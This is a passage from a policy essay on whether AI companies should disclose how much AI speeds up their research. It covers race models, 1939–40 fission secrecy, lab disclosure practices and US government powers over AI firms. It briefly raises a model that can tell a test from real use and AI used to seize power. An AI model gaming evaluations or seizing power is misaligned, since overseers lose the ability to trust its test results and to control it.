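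In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *q* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. When *q* is 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous only in races where a modest lead nearly guarantees a win.

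When states learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are nearly level and cut safety to win. The more luck decides the race, the less a state gains by cutting corners. States that know they are level respond quickly by taking more care, while a weak state that cannot see its rival responds more slowly. In this model too, complete ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge, but a company that tracks its own progress cannot be completely ignorant.

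If this is right, the argument for silence should get stronger as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. American, Soviet and German physicists were still publishing important results on fission in 1939, when estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American scientists began to conceal their work in about 1940, as success began to look realistic. AI research automation could likewise make a race more decisive, by replacing the search for lucky ideas with a process that converts compute into progress at a predictable rate. A company that announces such a process also tells rivals that small leads now matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger even when it is wrong.

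Its historical cases are suggestive but too few and too varied to test the model. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. This fits the prediction for two close rivals when one reveals its progress. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and had its first in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race. But it isn't clear which of South Africa's neighbours could have raced, and despite the secrecy, the United States was suspicious enough to cut off the country's nuclear fuel.

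A laggard's response also depends on its capability and its hostility toward the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another model of competing states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a capable and highly hostile one may use it while still behind. The same announcement might therefore discourage a weak competitor and provoke a strong, hostile one.

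### Why an agreed slowdown needs the opposite

The teams in these models cannot agree to hold back, and cannot check whether the other side has done so. Real companies watch one another for years, and some of their leaders say they would accept a mutual slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

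*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. It models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm progresses. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does too.

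If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to carry on alone. If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps improving, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. With a short enough delay, both firms always stop eventually, and the shorter the delay, the less they overshoot on average.

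A company that keeps quiet cannot get credit for pausing, because outsiders can't tell whether it has paused or is going faster than ever.

More transparency does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival is irrational and would never stop. In their worked example, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Suppose that unit is a year and each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop at once, though they might also race forever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, no firm ever stops. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping becomes possible again.

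The gap in the middle appears because, when news travels faster, a firm loses less by racing on until it sees that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for that, neither stops. The example requires so little trust only because the danger is so extreme, and the exact months mean little. But it shows that increasing openness partway can destroy an agreement that full openness would support.

In *Import AI 468*, a newsletter issue that summarises the paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes this complication and still concludes that any slowdown will need companies to share reliable information about their AI development. That conclusion is fair if detection becomes fast, but it doesn't address the risk of getting only partway there.

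Companies could also agree to pacing, a milder step than stopping, in which they limit how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed, and the risk of disaster appears only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. When both firms pace, each advances at exactly *g*.

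This second model includes the gap between the AI models a company has and those it has released. A firm's internal progress becomes visible to its rival only after a lag, *L*. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore run at full speed for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of a firm that keeps the agreement, as a fraction of full speed. If that speed is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing too, but it can never catch up unless the cheating firm slows down.

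Whether the lead is worth having depends on the danger. If the danger is low, the firms race whatever the lag. If it is high enough, pacing remains possible whatever the lag, because a firm that cheated would risk its own profits too. At levels of danger in between, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough.

With a constant risk whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples, pacing is impossible below a risk of 0.5 per unit of time. The firms can tolerate a lag of 0.09 units at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75, and 0.61 at 0.9. At 1 or above, they can tolerate any lag. The units are arbitrary, but the pattern shows that secrecy does the most damage to an agreement when the danger is serious without being overwhelming.

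AI research automation probably makes this problem worse than the model implies. The model fixes the top speed at 1. If automation doubled it while safety work stayed at 0.5, a cheat with a six-month lag would gain nine months of ordinary full-speed work instead of three. The model also assumes that an internal AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A company that uses its best system for research benefits immediately, so it has more to gain from cheating, and some of the danger arrives before the rival can see anything.

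The same ignorance therefore has opposite effects depending on whether the rivals have an agreement. Without one, a team that doesn't know how close the race is cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it win, which can make it more careful. Under an agreement, a firm that cannot see its rival's progress has to wonder whether the rival is cheating, and knows it could cheat undetected. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

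Secrecy can also keep rivals from starting to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. If both sides were hiding their progress, neither could tell whether a deal was possible.

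A company thus has some reason to stay quiet if it expects no agreement, but if it wants one, it has to be open about its progress, at least with the rivals it wants to bind. Opening up at the last minute would be hard, because rivals will have spent years guessing at its progress and will have little reason to believe the first reassuring figure it publishes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an independent reviewer who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

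### Racing against a lead that does not exist

Keeping a speed-up quiet to avoid a race makes sense only if rivals, left to guess, underestimate it. Suppose a company's speed-up multiplier is 1.5. If its main competitor assumes it is 1.2, the true figure might alarm the competitor, and silence might keep things calm. If the competitor assumes it is 5, it is already racing against a much larger speed-up than the real one, and the true figure would reassure it.

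There are good reasons to expect rivals to guess high about each other's AI capabilities. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count planes or missiles, and existing tests of it are imprecise. Military planners are also supposed to prepare for bad cases. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay from Eric Drexler's blog, adds that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that ambiguity that one culture accepts can look like deception in another. A company that goes quiet after years of publishing might mean to calm its competitors, but they could just as well conclude that it has found something.

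Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example is the missile gap of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would conclude that it was far behind and give up. The real numbers stayed secret. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40.

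Soviet secrecy and boasting caused this together, because the boasts took the place of the information that was kept secret. The AI industry similarly combines private evidence with public hype, so a foreign government has to work out which claims to believe. Even if one company said nothing, its rivals would still judge it by the most prominent claims from the rest of the industry.

The obvious remedy is to publish the truth when it is reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up if it had credibly shared its capabilities. Its word alone would not have been enough, since a rival would say that it was moving slowly whether or not this was true. And if a company publishes only its reassuring figures, competitors will take it as bad news when the company stops publishing.

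The truth about a rival's progress may also come too late. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In the missile race, the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles when it discovered that it had been ahead all along. Four years later, it had more than 1,000.

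## How developers have practised restraint in what they say

Before any government was building an atomic bomb, physicists were arguing about whether to publish the research that could lead to one. Their dilemma resembles that of an AI company deciding whether to announce a speed-up, because much of the argument concerned a single number. That number was how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases, on average, when a neutron splits it, a process called fission. If more than one of the released neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction grows by itself. In early 1939 nobody had measured the number. Publishing it would help governments judge whether a bomb was worth attempting, though it would not teach anyone to build one.

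### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw the danger years before most of his colleagues. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he envisioned would never work, and they considered secrecy alien to science.

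Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939, when he heard that scientists in Europe had discovered fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. In his reminiscences, printed in Fleming and Bailyn's *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled urging physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that steps to prevent publication might be necessary and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later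 Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he too was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the finding, but Fermi did not. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, also records this disagreement. Fermi went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers. When the French result appeared, he argued that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because they could read his work without sharing their own.

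Szilard and his friends then proposed a detailed agreement. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, went along with it, and so did a competing group in Washington. The French were the main holdouts.

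Joliot-Curie's team had several reasons to refuse. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might lose funding for nuclear power, which they considered a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery as the French team, so the Americans already seemed to be disclosing their work. The official American history, the Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined the pact.

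On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government and started experiments. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Official research programmes followed in Britain and Germany.

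This is good evidence that publishing a number can start a race without revealing a method, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented the race. Fission was a German discovery, the press was already writing about nuclear weapons, and any well-equipped laboratory could eventually have counted the neutrons. A successful pact might have delayed the race by some months, which could have mattered a great deal with a war about to start.

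### The graphite measurement

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. In February 1940, Szilard held back a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. His most important success came that spring, when he helped keep a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson out of print. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and they had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, took Szilard's side and the figure stayed secret.

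The physicists did tell their own government. According to the Smyth Report, Alexander Sachs, who was lobbying the White House for them, reported the result to President Roosevelt's aide in May 1940 to argue for more support. This selective disclosure had nothing to do with fear of a state takeover. Szilard had been trying to get the government to do more to fund research and enforce secrecy. At a meeting in April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

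German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This assumes that German physicists would have seen the figure, trusted it over their own measurement, and obtained suitable graphite. But the suggestion is still the most persuasive case for silence in this history.

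In this case the physicists withheld a technical result that a rival could use immediately. In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper containing another such result. Turner had worked out that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium, but he didn't realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb. These successes support keeping methods secret, as AI companies already do for commercial reasons. They are weaker support for hiding the size of an AI speed-up, which is more like the French neutron count.

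In June 1940 *Physical Review* published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because the two authors had not seen its connection to fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that read papers on fission before publication and decided which to hold back. (Weart dates Breit's initiative to around the beginning of June; the Smyth Report puts the proposal in April.) Authors were promised later publication with the original date, so that they kept credit for their work. The scheme was voluntary, and within weeks it covered all American fission research. By then German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed censorship six months earlier accepted it. Szilard had also suggested paying younger scientists for what they lost by not publishing.

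### The clue in the silence

The censorship itself was publicly known. TIME magazine reported on the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and on *Physical Review*, which had so little new research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) helped discover that uranium can split without being hit by a neutron. The discovery was published in *Physical Review*, in what the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books describes as an important paper that then became publicly invisible. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, noticed that foreign articles on uranium, once regular, had disappeared. He concluded that the research had become military and that other countries were working on a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading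 scientists and officials, and to Stalin. On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved a resolution to resume work on uranium.

Popular accounts treat Flyorov's letter to Stalin as decisive. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), for instance, says Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme on Flyorov's advice. The biographical entry is more careful, citing Sergei Kaftanov, a wartime science official who received one of Flyorov's letters and recalled that they were one of the essential factors. Soviet spies had also found out about the Anglo-American effort. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, dates the first intelligence reports to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 and credits them with the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center's introduction to a Kurchatov letter mentions both the scientists and the spies. Igor Kurchatov, who led the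 Soviet project, was still pleading for more support after it began, so learning about a rival's bomb did not immediately produce an all-out race.

Flyorov's inference was correct, but the silence would have looked just as suspicious if the Americans had made little progress. For more than a year, they were doing rather little. The Smyth Report lists sixteen approved uranium projects by November 1941, with a total cost of about $300,000, while a single radiation laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. A foreign physicist who had judged the American effort by its secrecy could easily have overestimated it.

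The journals' silence revealed the project because they had previously published so much. An AI company that has never disclosed its speed-up can stay silent without giving rivals a similar clue.

### Early AI policies of not publishing

One of the first explicit policies of silence in AI came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California nonprofit that researches how to keep advanced AI under control. In *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety.

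MIRI withheld research because its staff thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders wasted time, and found that they thought more freely in closed meetings. They also worried that a better theory of how to control AI might help others build more powerful AI. These reasons had little to do with alarming rivals. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, used two pieces of mathematics to explain the worry about helping others. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors but does not make calculations faster, so publishing something similar would be harmless. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to developing the systems that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would find, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

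MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the experiment was useful because it would produce evidence about the policy's consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

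The experiment was a poor test of whether silence slows a race. MIRI was not building leading AI models, and outsiders cannot judge how much its withheld ideas would have helped companies that were. Soares had noted that if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theory was unlikely to affect the pace much. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top priority.

Anthropic's restraint is a better test because it had a model that rivals would have noticed. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also wanted to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced capabilities, even without publishing how they worked. The second precaution is much closer to the race-avoidance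 motive, because a demonstration shows what is possible even if it doesn't reveal the technique.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, starting the public chatbot boom some months after Anthropic could have. By the time of its 2023 post, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, saying that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. The delay may have postponed the boom, but it could not prevent it once a competitor was willing to release a similar product.

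One reader was sceptical of Anthropic's justification for the later release. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, the reader had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. Yet Claude seemed to the reader more advanced than anything public. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is staying just behind the leader, because they cannot see how capable other companies' unreleased models are.

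### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI tried to estimate how much a quieter launch would help. The *GPT-4 system card*, a document about the model's risks released with GPT-4 in March 2023, has a short section on "acceleration risk". OpenAI used the term to mean the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. This is broader than AI speeding up AI research, but it includes the harms feared by a company that wants to avoid a race.

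OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the GPT-4 launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of either effect, and it called its forecasting approach "still experimental".

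In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could intensify the race, including government innovation policies and scientists passing on practical know-how. Quieter publicity would do little to change most of these conditions.

OpenAI took race avoidance seriously enough to study it, but did not wait the further six months that its own forecasters thought would help. It had already spent six months on safety research and testing, citing the risk of racing as one reason. It described the launch as a "balance" between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. The acceleration section does not explain why this balance ruled out a longer delay, or whether OpenAI followed the advice on publicity.

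OpenAI added, based on recent launches, that quiet publicity does less to slow a race when people can easily try the new capabilities. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI introduced it as a modest "research preview", but the subdued announcement hardly mattered once millions of people had tried it. Customers cannot try an internal speed-up, so silence about one could work better than a quiet product launch, at least until the company releases the resulting models.

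### Christiano's case for sharing

A few months after the GPT-4 launch, Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the risk of acceleration did not justify withholding information about what AI can do. The argument covers test results, the tests themselves, descriptions of AI agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements when they are hard to separate from the results. Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and was encouraging it to publish more.

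Christiano accepted that such information could attract investment and help researchers improve their systems, but he thought underestimating AI was more dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak will not protect it properly against theft, and may wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can do. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

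He argued in part that published results mostly inform people outside the field, because people who build language models already have a good sense of their abilities. The most enthusiastic developers were already pushing as hard as compute, money and the supply of trained scientists allowed, so more excitement would add relatively little speed, whereas governments and safety teams would respond more readily to clear evidence.

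If good news brings investment forward, companies use up some easy improvements early and have fewer left for later. Christiano estimated that speeding up progress by one day through better AI agents would slow it by about half a day later on, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. On these estimates, losing one day early and gaining half a day later comes out even. If a later day were worth four times as much, the early acceleration would be a net benefit.

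This timing argument had weakened by late 2026. Christiano noted that the estimate of half a day applied to an area with little investment. In areas with heavy investment, he expected early progress to give back no time later, or even to lose more time. The leading companies now invest heavily in automating AI research. AI is also much more powerful than it was in 2023, so losing a day matters more now. Both changes make it riskier to bring investment forward. They do not affect his argument about who learns from disclosure, which may even be stronger now that the leading companies have their own experience of automation and most legislators do not.

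Christiano also favoured AI agents because they work through steps that people can read, so he worried less about speeding them up. That reasoning does not necessarily apply to publishing a company's overall speed-up. His estimate of a five-to-tenfold benefit did not depend on agents being especially safe, but it was a guess about capability information in general, and he said the post was not a complete or convincing argument. The next day, ARC Evals published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested.

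### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would start an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he wrote that he had changed his mind because he now expected rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless." If he is right, developers who stay silent lose the benefits of outside scrutiny and gain almost nothing.

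He was particularly confident that the Chinese government would find out. He thought that publishing a company's internal capabilities and its argument that they are safe would mostly tell Chinese officials things they already knew from spying or that would not help them go faster. He added that company leaders and the White House would be inclined to exaggerate how much publishing would help China. He also stopped treating openness as all or nothing. A company could tell the public what its latest systems can do, and let scientists study them, without releasing the weights.

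The fission history supports him only in part. Soviet intelligence discovered the Anglo-American project even though fission papers had stopped appearing in journals. But German physicists never learned the American graphite figure, and made a serious mistake without it. A government that knows a rival is making fast progress may not know the result that explains how.

Kokotajlo proposed publishing internal test scores, giving at least ten thousand outside researchers access to internal models, and letting employees speak freely. In the discussion under his essay, one reader objected that he was thinking about the wrong rivals. The reader argued that American AI companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn much more from disclosure than China would. The reader thought disclosure would help competitors choose research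 directions, raise money, and train their own models on a better model's answers.

Another participant replied that people in the industry and investors probably already knew roughly what was happening, while the public and politicians could dismiss it as hype if they had no credible evidence. The participant also asked whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. If not, keeping those rivals ignorant would preserve a lead without making anyone safer. The first reader partly agreed, but suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way, and that a rule applying to everyone could not achieve this.

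The objection is strongest against giving outsiders access to models, because competitors could copy a model's behaviour or learn from how it works. Publishing a progress multiplier doesn't let them do either. Kokotajlo's assumption that everyone is already racing as fast as they can is probably too strong, since even a well-funded company can move more staff and chips into automation. But his argument only requires that the harm from any further acceleration caused by the news be smaller than the benefit of letting outsiders see what is happening.

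### Anthropic's practice by 2026

Anthropic's 2023 statement said that code-writing models were making AI researchers more productive, and that this was the beginning of a feedback loop that could make progress "especially swift". But it gave no figures, and the same post included the policy of being careful about demonstrations.

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing such figures itself and letting METR publish an estimate of its speed-up. Three years earlier the company had avoided displaying capabilities that might encourage competitors, but it was now publicising its own acceleration as something the world needed to prepare for.

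Anthropic partly anticipated this change in the 2023 post, writing that if AI safety proved extremely difficult, its role would be to collect evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm". Publicising an acceleration fits that role, though it also served Anthropic's interests because the company was about to sell shares.

Anthropic's policy on disclosing methods changed much less. It gave much the same reason for redacting METR's assessment as it had given in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research.

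## Why fear of the state can lead to silence, private briefings or public appeals

Leo Szilard spent 1939 and 1940 trying to interest the American government in his research. The executives of an AI company may want to avoid the government's interest, because officials who understood how fast the research was going might want to control it. Mild control could mean demanding reports or giving the military first access to a new model. Officials could also force the company to accept a contract it dislikes, or require security clearances for its staff. They could ban foreigners from using its models, forbid it to publish, order it to stop training new models or, most drastically, nationalize it.

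Government restrictions well short of nationalization could ruin an AI company. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that a leading model earns good margins only until competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves a company less time to recover its costs. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies a government might approve. A company can therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet even if it thinks nationalization is very unlikely.

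### What American law allows

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Nationalizing an AI company against its will would probably need a new law. But existing laws give a president several ways to control parts of its business.

| Instrument | What it can do to an AI company | Main limit | Effect on what outsiders learn |
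|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first; perhaps force the company to accept contracts | Doubtful for products the company does not make | None directly |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand information | Gives no control over the research | Officials could learn the progress multiplier |
| Export controls | Keep technology from foreigners, including foreign staff | Do not give the technology to the government | Discourage sharing of technical detail |
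| Emergency economic powers | Block deals with foreign investors or customers | Need a declared emergency and a foreign connection | Little |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Forbid disclosure of an invention in a patent application | The company can decide not to seek a patent | Can hide a method, but hardly a speed-up |
| Procurement exclusion | Shut the company out of government work | Does not cover contractors' private business | None directly |

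Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds of power in Title I of the Korean War-era act. The first, which officials use routinely, moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue. For an AI company, that would mean serving the Pentagon first, with the same model everyone else gets. Under the second, the president can make companies accept new contracts and can control how they distribute goods and services. This power is much broader on paper, but courts have barely tested it.

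Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use the Defense Production Act to get something a company does not sell. If the Pentagon wanted a model without the usage limits in the company's contract, it could argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed. The company could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it offers an unrestricted version to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the company could argue that its training choices are protected speech. Neither order would transfer ownership. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

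Congress may also narrow Title I. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would limit its priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. Current law leaves much more to the president's judgment. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move that date to 11 December. A stopgap law funding the government until 11 December took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

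Title VII of the act, which lets the government demand information, is the part most relevant to a company that is keeping quiet. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. A future president could use the same power to ask for a company's progress multiplier. Lying in reply could be a crime, so a company that hides its acceleration from the state is counting on officials not to ask.

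Export controls can affect a company's own laboratory, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. According to a Reuters story quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone in June 2026 after an order to cut off all foreign nationals. These controls generally don't cover information a company has already published, so they are a poor way to suppress a published multiplier.

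The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could affect an AI company through its foreign investors and customers, but it is badly suited to directing domestic research. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) take that ruling as a sign that courts will resist sweeping new uses of old security laws.

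The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials bar an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. An AI company can avoid such an order by keeping its methods as trade secrets and never filing, and a speed-up is not itself an invention. The government could impose broader secrecy through contracts for classified work, because staff who do that work need clearances and accept limits on what they can say.

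Two procurement laws let officials exclude a supplier they consider a "supply chain risk". One covers only the Pentagon and gives the supplier no notice. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, can cover the whole government and normally gives the supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported use of either law before 2026, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

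### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had accepted in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all military AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

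On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act would require the government to treat Claude as essential to national defence, while the risk label would mean that Claude was too dangerous to use.

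The administration chose the label. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. That ban could have shut Anthropic down, because its cloud providers, Amazon and Google, are major Pentagon contractors. Yet Hegseth also gave the military six months to phase Claude out, and American forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after the president's announcement. The next day OpenAI announced a classified contract with limits that sounded much like Anthropic's but may have been easier for the government to override.

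Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the government's conduct was close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization" of the industry, and expected the designation to fail in court. Their prediction proved partly correct in August, when federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the two procurement laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

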